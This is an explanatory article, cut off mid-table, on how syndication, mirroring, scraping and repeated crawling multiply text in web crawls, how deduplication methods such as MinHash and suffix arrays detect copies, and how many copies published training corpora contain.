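# Syndicated, Mirrored and Scraped Text in Web Crawls: How Copies Shape What Language Models Learn

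## How one text becomes many in a web crawl

A web crawl is a collection of web pages that a program called a crawler has downloaded, mostly by following links. Search engines crawl the web to build their indexes. Text from crawled pages also makes up a large part of the typical pretraining corpus, the text on which a large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word).

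Some texts appear many times in a web crawl. Hundreds of newspapers may carry the same news agency report, other sites republish Wikipedia, and the crawler revisits pages it has already saved. Developers remove some of the copies, which they call deduplication, but they differ in how many they remove and what they count as a copy. The remaining copies determine how often a model is trained on a given text, and may affect which claims and writing habits it learns.

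### From crawl to corpus

Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit founded in 2007, runs the crawl used to build most openly documented corpora and gives the results away. According to its home page, *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*, the archive holds over 300 billion pages. Common Crawl publishes the archive in periodic snapshots. According to its *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the newest snapshot holds 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts, which the crawler fetched in two weeks. Each snapshot comes in several formats, including WARC files, which hold the code of the pages, and the much smaller WET files, which hold only the plain text.

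In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, three Common Crawl researchers count over 90 of its archives since 2013 (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026). They list C4, The Pile, RefinedWeb, Dolma and FineWeb among the training corpora that draw on these archives. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, written for the Mozilla Foundation, Baack (2024) checked 47 text-generating models from 2019 to 2023 and found that at least 30 had used a filtered version of Common Crawl. For some of the others, including GPT-4, the developers had disclosed too little to tell.

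A snapshot is a sample of the web. Baack, who interviewed Common Crawl's main crawl engineer, explains that the organization keeps a database of known addresses and scores each domain by harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate it from other domains. A high score gets a domain into the snapshot and lets more of its pages in. Every snapshot includes part of Wikipedia, but never all of it. Copying a text therefore also raises the chance that the sample includes it. Suppose the crawler fetches any given page with probability 0.1. An essay at a single address then has a one-in-ten chance of being included. An agency story on 50 newspaper sites will appear five times on average, and if the fetches are independent, the chance that the crawler misses all 50 pages is 0.9⁵⁰, about half a percent.

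Before training on a snapshot, developers extract the text from the page code, filter out unwanted languages and low-quality pages, deduplicate what is left, and mix it with other material such as books and computer code. *ContinuousBench* (2026) documents a small pipeline of this kind for English news from September 2025, which extracted the articles, removed exact copies, then removed near-copies, keeping the longer article of each pair. After removing accidental copies, developers may deliberately repeat some documents in the mixing step, a practice called upsampling. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) treats such choices as a function that assigns every document a whole number: 0 drops it, 1 keeps it, and a higher number repeats it.

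### Routes by which a text multiplies

News is the route researchers have measured best. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text at different outlets, and sorted 150 of the matching pairs by origin. Twenty-seven were false alarms caused by login pages, report templates and the like. Of the 123 real copies, 52 were wire stories from agencies such as AP and Reuters, 40 were articles shared between papers with the same owner, 22 were other syndicated material (columns, public-radio pieces), 8 reproduced a press release or statement, and one came from an aggregator. An AI assistant drafted these labels. Two authors then labeled 100 pairs from the wider study without seeing the drafts, and always agreed with each other on whether a pair was a real copy.

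The articles in that sample came from Common Crawl's separate news crawl, which Baack found in the training data of only one of the 47 models he examined. The figures therefore show how newspapers republish stories, not how many copies a typical corpus contains. Sharing within one company can still be extensive. *Reading the News* (2026) describes an archive of 21.7 million Swedish articles from the publisher Bonnier News, whose publications often run each other's stories. Quality filters and the removal of near-duplicates together cut the archive to 14.6 million articles.

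Syndication also weakens a publisher's control over its text. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that American digital publishers demanded an end to the crawling of their sites in June 2026. A crawler that complies will skip the publishers' own sites, but it can still collect licensed reprints from other sites.

Mirrors reproduce all or much of another site, often for speed or protection against outages. Wikipedia's license lets anyone copy it, and some people who do so make changes. Ruwiki, which dates from 2023, is a version of the Russian Wikipedia that aims to comply with Russian government policy. Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched in October 2025, is a larger and better-documented case. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded nearly all of its 885,279 entries and found that 56%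 carried a notice crediting Wikipedia. These entries had an average similarity of 0.90 to their Wikipedia counterparts, on a scale that measures closeness of meaning rather than the share of identical words. Some passages were verbatim. An entry on an Indian power station repeated the Wikipedia article's slip "Commissioned on 1996" but carried no notice, so a search for the notice would miss some copies.

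Scraper sites fill their pages by automatically copying or rewriting other sites' text. In August 2023 Brewster, Wang and Palmer (2023), in *Misinformation Monitor*, identified 37 sites that used chatbots to rework mainstream news without credit. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reported that the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach had found more than 15,000 such sites in French alone. Some of their articles were translated from outlets such as Politico and Euronews, and others were paraphrased. Fewer than 300 operators ran most of the sites. The two searches differed too much in scope to give a growth rate, but rewriting has plainly become easy. It also happens on sites that aren't meant to deceive. The American company Nota set up AI-written sites for places that had lost their local papers, and closed them after it emerged that the system had plagiarized local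 journalists, according to OECD's *AI-Powered Local News Network Shuts Down After Plagiarism Scandal* (2026). Metales and colleagues found only one aggregator among the pairs they labeled, but this is weak evidence that such copying is rare, because their articles predate modern chatbots and their matching method cannot detect rewritten text.

A single page can also have several addresses. Sites serve the same article with and without "www", in a print version, or under links that end in tracking codes. A crawler that keeps its records by address may save each one. Some operators create extra addresses on purpose. The security company Recorded Future (2025) found that CopyCop, a Russian influence network, was using subdomains as mirrors, with prefixes such as "news." in front of a site's name.

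Crawlers also create copies by returning to the same addresses. Of the 2.20 billion pages in the November snapshot, 767.9 million were at addresses that Common Crawl had never visited, so about 65% were return visits. A return visit can find new text, since a newspaper's front page changes by the hour, but articles change much less. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected articles by state-owned and state-influenced media from FineWeb, a corpus whose makers had deduplicated each snapshot separately. When the researchers kept only the latest version at each address, the English part shrank from 79 million articles to 21 million, so the average article had been present almost four times. They also compared the versions of 3,000 articles that had appeared repeatedly and found that 59% were identical, while the rest differed slightly in headers, footers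 or layout.

Paris and colleagues offer a simple model of how such copies build up. If a share α of addresses survives from one crawl to the next, and each crawl fetches a share c of the live ones, then an address lasts α/(1−α) crawls on average, and the crawler fetches its page cα/(1−α) times. With α at 0.95 and c at 0.3 (values chosen here for illustration), the result is 19 crawls and about six fetches. No single pair of values fitted Common Crawl, so the researchers split it into a persistent core, which the crawler fetches every time, and a shell whose membership keeps changing. They fitted the model to whole domains, so it can't give the number of copies of a particular page, but it suggests that repeated crawling favors long-lived, well-linked sites.

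Long quotations copy a passage onto pages that are otherwise original. Speeches, court rulings, license terms and boilerplate spread this way. Metales and colleagues found different news stories that matched only because they ended with the same rating-agency disclaimer, and the same one-sentence Wikipedia credit appears on 496,058 Grokipedia pages. Counting copies of whole documents misses most of this repetition.

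### Exact, near and semantic duplicates

The routes produce copies that vary in how closely they match the original. This matters because deduplication tools find some kinds far more easily than others. An invented news item shows the range.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | The Harwick reservoir reached 91 percent of capacity on Monday. The water board will lift its hosepipe ban on Friday. |
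| Exact duplicate | The Harwick reservoir reached 91 percent of capacity on Monday. The water board will lift its hosepipe ban on Friday. |
| Near-duplicate | HARWICK (Staff) – The Harwick reservoir reached 91% of capacity on Monday. The water board will lift its hosepipe ban on Friday. Read more local news. |
| Semantic duplicate | People in Harwick can use their hosepipes again from Friday, when the water board ends its ban. By Monday the town's reservoir was 91 percent full. |

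An exact duplicate matches its original character for character. A near-duplicate, or fuzzy duplicate, has small changes of wording, layout or surrounding text. Most edited news agency stories are near-duplicates, as are later captures of a page with a new footer. A semantic duplicate, such as a translation, gives the same meaning in different words. Metales and colleagues used a common matching method that linked 92% of edited reprints to their originals but none of the versions that language models had reworded.

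Semantic duplicates can also be written independently. Two reporters who both attended the water board's meeting might write items as close in meaning as the first and last rows of the table without copying each other. A developer who removes all semantic duplicates will remove independent confirmation along with the copies.

### Copy count and exposure

Training consists of a very large number of small adjustments. The training software feeds the model a stretch of text, checks how much probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and shifts the model's parameters so that this text becomes slightly more probable. Suppose that all texts have the same length, that L₁, L₂ and so on are the model's prediction errors on the distinct texts in a corpus, and that n₁, n₂ and so on are their copy counts. In one pass through a corpus of N documents, training works to reduce

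(n₁L₁ + n₂L₂ + …) / N.

A text with forty copies appears about forty times in each pass over the training data, so it carries about forty times the weight of a text that occurs once. Only experiments can show whether its effect on the finished model is also forty times as large, because a model has less to learn from a passage it already predicts well.

Discussions of duplication often confuse three numbers: how many copies of a text exist on the web, how many remain in the corpus after deduplication, and how many times a model trains on the text. Suppose an agency story appears on 300 sites, and the crawler saves at least one of those pages in each of 40 snapshots. If deduplication catches every copy, a developer who deduplicates each snapshot separately keeps 40 copies, while one who deduplicates across all the snapshots keeps one. In a single pass, the first developer's model trains on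 the story 40 times and the second's trains on it once. If both developers upsample news threefold, the figures become 120 and three.

Researchers count copies in crawls because nobody can count them on the whole web. *Infini-News* (2026), a searchable collection of 1.3 billion articles from Common Crawl's news crawl, deliberately includes duplicates, and its documentation includes a warning that frequencies in the collection reflect syndication. A phrase that occurs 10,000 times there may have appeared in a particular model's training data 10,000 times or only a handful of times, depending on how the developer processed the text.

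### Training and retrieval

Copies can also reach a model's answers through retrieval, when the model looks up web pages while answering. What a model learns in training stays in its parameters until someone trains it again, whereas a retrieved page affects only the current answer. Deduplicating the training corpus does not remove copies from search results. Metales and colleagues tested the effect of copies by placing reports with false claims about invented people directly in the prompt. Phi4, a fairly small Microsoft model, accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reprints from different outlets. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, which was not statistically significant, and fell to zero when a note explained that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. Li and colleagues found that retrieving a country's state media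 moved models' answers on territorial disputes toward that country's claims. They count 118 million articles in their collection when they study training corpora and 58 million, one per address, when they use it for retrieval. Someone who sees only a chatbot's answer often cannot tell whether it came from training or retrieval.

### Questions for the evidence

Editors reprint what they expect readers to want, so a text that many people chose to republish may deserve more weight in a model's training than a page nobody quoted. But the number of copies is poor evidence that a text is true, because forty reprints of an agency story rest on one reporter's work. The case for removing copies depends on how much each consideration matters in actual models.

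For claims, the evidence has to show whether a model becomes more likely to repeat a falsehood that appears in many copies, whether a correction with fewer copies has less effect, and whether rewritten copies have more effect than identical ones. For style, the worry is that news agency prose, press releases and legal boilerplate take up more of the corpus than their readership justifies, though strict deduplication might also remove forms of writing that are repetitive by nature. Copying could also affect a model's values, because governments and companies can pay to put the same message on hundreds of sites, while small publishers and people with minority views mostly cannot. For safety, a person who plants a text to change a model's behavior has an obvious reason to plant it many times, and the question is whether deduplication stops them or only makes them paraphrase.

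## How deduplication decides that two texts are the same

A web crawl contains no record of who copied whom, so developers have to infer copying from the texts. They cannot compare every text with every other, because five billion documents form more than 12 quintillion pairs. Practical methods instead compare something much shorter than the text, such as a few numbers computed from it. The information lost in shortening determines which copies a method misses and which different texts it treats as the same.

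### From whole documents to word sequences

The simplest method uses a hash function, a procedure that turns a text of any length into a number of fixed size. Identical texts always get the same number, and different texts almost never share one, so sorting a corpus by these numbers brings exact duplicates together. Hashing whole documents produces almost no false matches, but it misses every near-duplicate because even one extra space changes the number completely. It takes so little compute that developers still run it first. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as the first of three stages, ahead of two slower ones that look for near-duplicates.

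To find near-duplicates, developers usually cut each text into overlapping word sequences, also called n-grams or shingles. The invented Harwick story begins with the five-word sequences "The Harwick reservoir reached 91" and "Harwick reservoir reached 91 percent". If A and B are the sets of sequences in two texts, their Jaccard similarity is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of sequences the texts share, divided by the number of different sequences found in either. J is 1 when the sets are the same and 0 when they have nothing in common.

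The Harwick original has 16 five-word sequences. The near-duplicate, with its dateline, its "91%" and its closing link, has 21. They share 10 of the 27 distinct sequences, so J is only 0.37, although any reader would call them the same story. The same edits to a 400-word article would leave J at about 0.96. Light editing can therefore keep a short copy from being detected, while long articles match despite important changes. Replacing one word in the middle of a 400-word article with "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, but it alters only five sequences and leaves J at 0.975.

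### MinHash and the odds of detection

Computing J for every pair would take far too long. MinHash, which the computer scientist Andrei Broder described in 1997, estimates J from short signatures. A hash function gives every word sequence an effectively random number, and the software keeps only the smallest number from each text. When two texts are compared, every sequence found in either one is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The two minimums match if that sequence occurs in both texts and differ otherwise. The chance of a match is therefore the number of shared sequences divided by the number of distinct sequences across both texts, which is J. For the two Harwick items, it is 10/27.

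A single minimum gives a poor estimate of J, so the software repeats the procedure with k different hash functions and stores the k minimums as the text's signature. It then estimates J as the share of positions where two signatures match, with a standard error of √(J(1−J)/k). With 112 hash functions and a true J of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.04.

That still leaves quintillions of signatures to compare. The remedy is to divide each signature into r buckets of b values and look only for texts that agree on a whole bucket, which sorting or a lookup table finds quickly. The odds follow in four steps. Two texts agree on all b values of one bucket with probability Jᵇ. They fail to do so with probability 1 − Jᵇ. They fail in all r buckets with probability (1 − Jᵇ)ʳ. So the method catches the pair with probability

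1 − (1 − Jᵇ)ʳ.

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used five-word sequences and 14 buckets of 8 hashes. A pair with J = 0.8 has a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, of agreeing in any one bucket, and about a 92% chance of agreeing in at least one of the 14. For a pair with J = 0.5, the chance of agreeing in at least one bucket is about 5%. The team later applied the same setting to other languages in *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), but first had to find software that splits text into words, since Chinese and many Southeast Asian languages do not mark word boundaries with spaces.

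Other developers have chosen quite different odds. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, used 9,000 hash functions, which makes the change from missing to catching much sharper. Penedo and colleagues thought the extra precision not worth the computing. The Polish historical corpus *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) and the Somali web corpus *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) both used 64 functions but grouped them differently. The formula gives these chances of catching a pair:

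| Setting | J = 0.5 | J = 0.7 | J = 0.8 | J = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penedo and colleagues, 14 buckets of 8 | 5% | 56% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Lee and colleagues, 450 buckets of 20 | 0.04% | 30% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| *Wieszcz-XIX*, 8 buckets of 8 | 3% | 38% | 77% | 99% |
| *SomaliWeb v1*, 16 buckets of 4 | 64% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The Somali setting is less risky than it looks because a shared bucket only makes a pair a candidate. The software then computes the exact J and accepts the pair if it is 0.8 or more. It also uses three-word sequences, which give the same two texts a higher J than longer sequences do. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which describes a multilingual corpus, combines FineWeb's 14 buckets of 8 with a check on the estimated J. Lee and colleagues check J and then edit similarity, which measures how few insertions, deletions and substitutions turn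 one text into the other. FineWeb has no second check, so it treats two documents as duplicates if they share a bucket. It catches 5% of pairs with J = 0.5, and these are false matches by its own target of 75% similarity.

Pages built from one template also produce false matches. A second check does not remove them because their wording really is almost the same, even though the few words that differ carry most of the information. Lee and colleagues found two advertisements in C4 that differed only in the flights they offered, one from Halifax to Basel and the other from Maui to Dubrovnik. Their method also matched two Wikipedia lists of Hum Award winners for different prizes.

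### Repeated passages

J also falls when somebody pastes a text into a longer one. If a 4,000-word roundup includes a 400-word agency story in full, J is about 0.1, and MinHash will almost never link the two. An alternative measure is containment, the share of the shorter text's sequences that also occur in the longer one, which is 100% here. Reflection reports using containment to keep test questions out of the training data, by removing any document that contains at least 30% of a question's 13-token sequences. For ordinary deduplication, developers more often search for the repeated passage itself.

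A suffix array makes this search possible. The software joins all the documents into one long string and lists every position in it, ordered alphabetically by the text that runs from there to the end of the string. For the word "banana", the ordered endings are a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. Entries that begin with the same passage are grouped together, like "ana" and "anana", both of which begin with "ana", so one pass through the list finds every repeated passage of at least a chosen length.

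Lee and colleagues set the minimum match length at 50 tokens. Matches shorter than 10 tokens were common in ordinary language. The researchers found no false matches among the 25-token matches they inspected, and they doubled that length to be safe. The method cuts out the repeated passage and leaves the rest of the document. It misses any copy in which a word changes at least once every 50 tokens, and it cannot match documents shorter than 50 tokens. Its false matches are repeated passages that belong in the document, such as quotations. Lee and colleagues warn that attributions are also often repeated, so deletion may remove the credit but leave the borrowed content.

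Hashing can also work on passages. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cuts documents at line and sentence ends, hashes the pieces and counts each one across the corpus. This method misses repetitions that run across a cut or cover only part of a piece. Before hashing prose, it replaces all numbers with a placeholder so that versions of a template match. Two otherwise identical reports that the Harwick reservoir was 91 percent full and 19 percent full would then count as the same passage.

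Memory limits all these methods. *LSHBloom* (2024) reports that the usual MinHash index for five billion documents takes up 277 terabytes, and proposes replacing it with Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To record a paragraph, the software uses several hash functions to pick positions in the row and sets the bits there to 1. To check a later paragraph, it looks up that paragraph's positions in the same way. If any bit there is still 0, the paragraph is new; otherwise the software treats it as a copy.

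*DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of how to build training corpora, explains that the filter never misses an item it has recorded but occasionally reports a new item as already recorded, because other items happen to have set the same bits. This error deletes a unique text. The paper also explains that the filter keeps no list of which items set the bits, so it cannot group duplicates or count copies, and it keeps the first copy it encounters.

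In practice, the duplicates a Bloom filter misses depend mostly on what developers record in it. The filter used for RealNews, a corpus of news articles from Common Crawl, recorded a hash of each article's first 100 characters. It would therefore miss a reprint with a new dateline and treat two different articles with the same opening as duplicates. Lee and colleagues later identified 13.63% of the training articles in RealNews as near-duplicates. Newer filters record many short word sequences from each paragraph or document, so they can also find near-duplicates.

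### Old newspapers as a test

The detection formula gives the chance of catching a pair with a certain J, but not the J that real copies have. Measuring the J of real copies requires a collection in which people have identified every copy, and nobody can check a web crawl by hand. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) uses historical newspapers, which print an agency story within days of its release, so annotators need to search only a short period. The collection, NEWS-COPY, has 27,210 articles and 122,876 duplicate pairs. Its core is the front pages of 973 newspapers on four days, two in 1930 and one each in 1955 and 1974.

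Student assistants started from groups of articles with at least a slight overlap in wording, removed incorrect links, merged groups that belonged together and then checked every article that had no match. They counted two articles as duplicates if both came from the same original article, however much an editor had cut it or a scanner had garbled it. They did not count updated stories or separate reports of the same event. Where two people labeled the same pairs, they agreed on 98.1% of them.

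The duplicates in the test set had an average J of 0.23, measured with five-word sequences. At that value FineWeb's setting catches a pair about once in 9,000 attempts. It could catch a much larger share of the NEWS-COPY duplicates if J varies widely between pairs. For example, if a quarter of the pairs had a J of 0.8 and the rest 0.04, the average would also be 0.23, but the setting would catch 23% of them. The real duplicates do vary widely. Nineteen percent have no ten-word sequence in common, while 69% share at least one of 15 words.

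Silcock and colleagues used the collection to compare word matching with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Training adjusts the network so that related texts get similar lists, and two texts count as duplicates if their embeddings are close enough. The researchers trained their embedding network on labeled pairs of articles. They also tested a slower version in which a second network processed the two texts in each of the most likely pairs together. They used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well each method's groups matched the human ones, with 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. MinHash scored 73.7, full comparison of word sequences 75.0, embeddings 91.5 and the two-network version 93.7.

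Much of the gap comes from bad scans. On the 1930 articles, MinHash scored 57.8 and embeddings 86.1; on the more cleanly scanned 1974 articles, they scored 85.7 and 95.7. Local editors also shortened stories to fit the page, and some articles lost their opening or continued on an inside page that isn't in the collection. Text that one website copies from another has no scanning errors and doesn't need to be cut to fit a page. Metales and colleagues could link most edited online reprints to their originals. An average J of 0.23 is therefore probably far too low for today's online reprints. It may still be realistic for scanned books and documents, which make up a large part of Beam's training data. *Wieszcz-XIX* notes that a clean transcription and a scan of another edition of the same work share so little wording that its MinHash step cannot match them.

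Silcock and colleagues also tried their network on about 13 million news articles from C4. It placed 902,019 of them in duplicate clusters, against 81,994 for MinHash. They checked 50 clusters that only the network had found, and 20% were false. Word matching therefore misses many copies on the modern web too, though the comparison favors the network because MinHash was set strictly, requiring a J of 0.8 with ten-word sequences.

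Embeddings make a different kind of mistake, usually matching separate articles about the same story. This accounted for 48 of the 50 false matches that the researchers examined in NEWS-COPY. One pair described a fire in Colorado in January 1930 that killed seven people, including five children. In the first report, the children were between a few months and 12 years old, and in the second, between 13 months and 15 years. Merging the two hides the disagreement. A network trained to recognize similar meaning, but not on copies, scored 70.0, worse than MinHash. Developers who want to remove semantic duplicates accept such matches deliberately, because they consider the same meaning enough reason to delete a text.

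### Chains and divided corpora

Every method that produces matching pairs must then group them into clusters. The usual rule is that if A matches C and B matches C, all three belong together, even if A and B do not match. Penedo and colleagues then keep one document from each cluster, chosen at random. The rule assumes that near-duplication is transitive, which it is not. *Evolution of a Web-Scale Near Duplicate Image Detection System* (2022) illustrates this with a series of pictures in which a cat turns into a dog. Each picture is a near-duplicate of the one before, and there is no obvious place to divide the series.

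The same can happen with a news page that is updated repeatedly. Suppose each saved version replaces a tenth of the word sequences in the previous one, always choosing sequences that have not changed yet. Neighboring versions have a J of 0.82, and FineWeb's setting links them about 96% of the time. The first and eleventh versions have no sequences in common, but if every neighboring pair is linked, they end up in the same cluster and deduplication keeps only one version of the page. A single false match can also join two large clusters. *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora* (2026) traces this warning to research on record linkage, the matching of database entries that describe the same person or thing.

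In the NEWS-COPY study, Silcock and colleagues normally limited chaining by splitting clusters held together by only a few links. Without this step, the MinHash score fell from 73.7 to 67.7, while the embedding score stayed at 91.5. Edit-distance checks also help by removing weak links before clustering, but they are slow. Reflection's report says the company skipped the full check for some very long documents and very repetitive clusters, accepting some false positives for speed.

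Dividing a corpus has the opposite effect. A suffix array for the 350-gigabyte C4 takes up 1.5 terabytes, and web corpora have since grown far larger, so developers commonly split the text into parts and search each separately. Copies in different parts never meet. Wang and colleagues work out the result for C copies that fall at random into N parts, when the software deletes every copy that has a match in its own part. A given copy survives if the other C − 1 all land elsewhere, so the expected share that remains is

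(1 − 1/N)^(C−1).

If pages are split at random into 50 parts and the software deletes every copy of a text that repeats within a part, a text with 40 copies keeps about 18 of them, and a text with 1,000 copies almost certainly disappears. If the software instead leaves one copy in each part, about 28 of the 40 remain, and 50 of the 1,000. This choice determines whether the most widely copied texts disappear or keep the most copies. The split is not always random. If all the pages from one site go into the same part, the software finds repetition within that site but may miss reprints elsewhere.

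Developers can avoid this by comparing every part with every other part and then merging the resulting groups, as *The Nordic Pile* (2023) did for its corpus of Nordic languages. This takes many comparisons, 1,225 for fifty parts.

### What the formula leaves open

A developer can use the detection formula to catch nearly all pairs above a chosen J and hardly any below it. The formula can't show whether 0.8 is a better threshold than 0.6, because none of its terms describe the model. An article and a version with one word corrected will almost certainly end up in the same cluster, and the copy that is kept may be the uncorrected one. Two rewrites of a false story may have a J near 0 and both stay in the corpus, although a model could learn the same falsehood from each.

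The number of copies gives some indication of what kind of text is being repeated. When Wang and colleagues read samples of repeated passages, those with very many copies were mostly templates, menus, license notices and advertisements, while those with few copies included ordinary paragraphs and quotations. But a model may need several copies of a quotation to learn it. Lee and colleagues also point out that people want a model to remember some repeated text, such as a public figure's words, and to forget other text, such as a phone number.

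## Counts of copies in the web and in training corpora

People counted copies on the web long before they trained language models on it, because duplicates took up space in search indexes and wasted crawling time. In 1997 Broder and three colleagues applied word-sequence matching to 30 million pages from the search engine AltaVista. With a threshold of J = 0.5, 12.3 million pages fell into clusters, 5.3 million of them in clusters of identical pages. Two years later Krishna Bharat and Broder compared hosts by their pages' addresses and found that about a tenth of the hosts at least partly mirrored another. Dennis Fetterly, Mark Manasse and Marc Najork downloaded 150 million pages every week for 11 weeks and reported in 2003 that 29% of pages were very similar to another page and 22% were virtually identical to another. Pages that were near-duplicates at the start usually still were ten weeks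 later.

These researchers counted pages as the crawler found them. A training corpus contains only what remains after filtering and, usually, some deduplication, so its proportion of copies depends as much on its makers' choices as on the web.

### Near and exact duplicates in published corpora

Lee and colleagues searched four English corpora for near-duplicates, using MinHash followed by the edit-similarity check. In C4, 3.04% of the training documents had a near-duplicate elsewhere in the training set. The rate was 13.63% in RealNews, 4.86% in the One Billion Word Benchmark (single sentences from news) and 0.39% in Wiki-40B (a cleaned version of Wikipedia). The makers of C4 and RealNews had already tried to remove duplicates, so the rates for those two corpora reflect only the copies they missed.

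In the two news collections, many of the near-duplicates were the same article published on several news sites with slightly different formatting. One sentence began "MINEOLA, N.Y. - New York officials say" in one copy and "(AP) - New York officials say" in another, and was otherwise identical. In C4 and Wiki-40B, much of the matching text was computer-generated and differed only in the names of places, businesses or products. Lee and colleagues describe these patterns from reading examples and give no percentages for them, so the 13.63% includes an unknown amount of text that was not syndicated.

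Counting repeated passages instead of documents ranks the corpora differently. Repeated 50-token passages contained 19.4% of the tokens in RealNews, 7.18% in C4 and 2.76% in Wiki-40B, but only 0.76% in the One Billion Word Benchmark, where about 90% of the sentences are too short for the method to match.

In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) hashed every document in ten corpora, a method that finds only exact duplicates. C4 had none, which is compatible with its near-duplicate rate of 3.04%. The English part of mC4, a much larger relative of C4, had 48,255 duplicates among 3.9 billion documents. In OSCAR, built from a single Common Crawl snapshot, 38% of documents had an identical copy, as did 49% in RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's first LLaMA model. The Pile had the highest rate among the text corpora, 66%, but its makers had deliberately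 repeated some of their sources.

These percentages include the copy that a developer would keep. OSCAR's 164.7 million duplicated documents form 19.9 million clusters, so keeping one from each would remove 144.8 million documents, or 34% of the corpus. The same calculation for RedPajama gives 26%. Excluding the kept copies lowers RedPajama's percentage more than OSCAR's because RedPajama's clusters average only two documents, while OSCAR's average eight.

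### Corpora built from many snapshots

Duplication rates rise steeply when a corpus combines many crawls. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) processed 26 half-yearly crawls of around 150 German academic domains from 2012 to 2025. The web pages yielded 785.8 million texts of more than 300 characters, and exact matching alone removed 86% of them, leaving 111.3 million. The PDF files repeated almost as much, with 15 million distinct files in 84.9 million captures.

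*K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025) reports a similar reduction for a general web corpus. The team, at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, began with 48.83 billion quality-filtered documents from 99 Common Crawl snapshots and some curated sources such as Wikipedia. Removing exact duplicates cut the count by 17%, to 40.21 billion. The team then used MinHash to find near-duplicates across all the snapshots together, and ended with about 6.4 billion English web documents. The overall reduction was 87%, but this is approximate because the starting count includes the curated sources.

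The two steps had different scopes, which probably explains why the 17% is so much lower than the 86% in the German crawls. The K2 Team calls its exact pass local and used a Bloom filter built for one billion entries, so it probably ran the filter on parts of the corpus separately and left most identical pages from different snapshots to the MinHash step.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, describes exact matching across the whole corpus, which left 12.7 billion documents. MinHash then ran separately on 32 parts and a suffix-array search on 56, which left 9.7 billion documents, 24% fewer. If documents were assigned to the 32 parts at random, two near-duplicates had only a 1-in-32 chance of landing in the same part, where MinHash could match them, but a cluster of 1,000 would shrink to about 32, one per part. The 24% is therefore probably well below the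 real share of near-duplicates, and must come mainly from large clusters.

Deduplicating a corpus in parts leaves detectable traces. The AI company Zyphra searched for duplicates in several corpora that had already been deduplicated. It found few in Dolma's web portion and in its own earlier corpus Zyda-1, both of which had been searched for duplicates across the whole corpus. In FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, the number of clusters of duplicates dropped sharply above a size of about 100 documents, which is consistent with nearly a hundred snapshots having been deduplicated separately. The DataComp-LM corpus, which was deduplicated in ten parts, showed a similar drop but still contained one cluster of almost a million documents.

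### Why the rates differ

The following table gives the main results. A surplus copy is any copy beyond the one that a developer would keep.

| Corpus | Source of the text | Match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | One snapshot | Exact | No duplicates |
| C4 | One snapshot | Near | 3.04% of documents have a copy |
| RealNews | News sites | Near | 13.63% have a copy |
| OSCAR | One snapshot | Exact | 38% have a copy; 34% are surplus |
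| RedPajama | Several collections | Exact | 49% have a copy; 26% are surplus |
| RefinedGAW, web pages | 26 crawls of academic sites | Exact | 86% are surplus |
| K2-V2, English web | 99 snapshots | Exact and near | About 87% are surplus |

Most of the variation in these counts has little to do with how much people copy. For example, C4 and OSCAR each come from one snapshot, but C4 had repeated passages removed before anyone counted copies.

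The number of snapshots matters even more. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) estimates that 73% of addresses on the academic web survive from one year to the next and that each crawl reaches about 46% of the pages. With half-yearly crawls, α in the earlier formula for repeated fetches is √0.73, or about 0.85, and an average address produces 2.7 captures. Monthly crawls with the same reach would produce about 17, over six times as many, even if no one copied the page.

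Differences in threshold have a smaller effect, but they make close comparisons unreliable. For example, Lee and colleagues' method and FineWeb's would give different duplication rates for the same corpus. Document length also matters, because the same small edit lowers J much more in a short document than in a long one.

Quality filters can also change a count by removing some copies of a text and keeping others. Zyphra found near-duplicates in one DataComp-LM cluster with quality scores ranging from about 0.04 to 0.2. A developer who removes documents scoring below 0.1 before counting copies would find a smaller cluster than one who counts first.

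### Many pairs and a few enormous clusters

Copy counts vary widely around the average. Lee and colleagues found that most clusters of near-duplicates in C4 contained just two documents. There were 1.8 million of these pairs, while only 280 clusters had more than 5,000 documents, and the largest had 250,933. Near-duplicates make up 3.04% of C4, or about 11 million documents, so the pairs account for about a third of them and the largest cluster for about 2%.

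The K2 Team's training mix shows how copy counts are distributed across web text after deduplication. The team recorded how many copies each text had before removing duplicates, then gave more weight to texts with more copies. Dividing the published shares by those weights recovers the distribution before weighting, provided the team applied the weights exactly. The figures below are shares of deduplicated web text, given separately for documents that the team's quality filter selected (about 22% of the total) and for the rest.

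| Copies before deduplication | Selected as high quality | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 76% |
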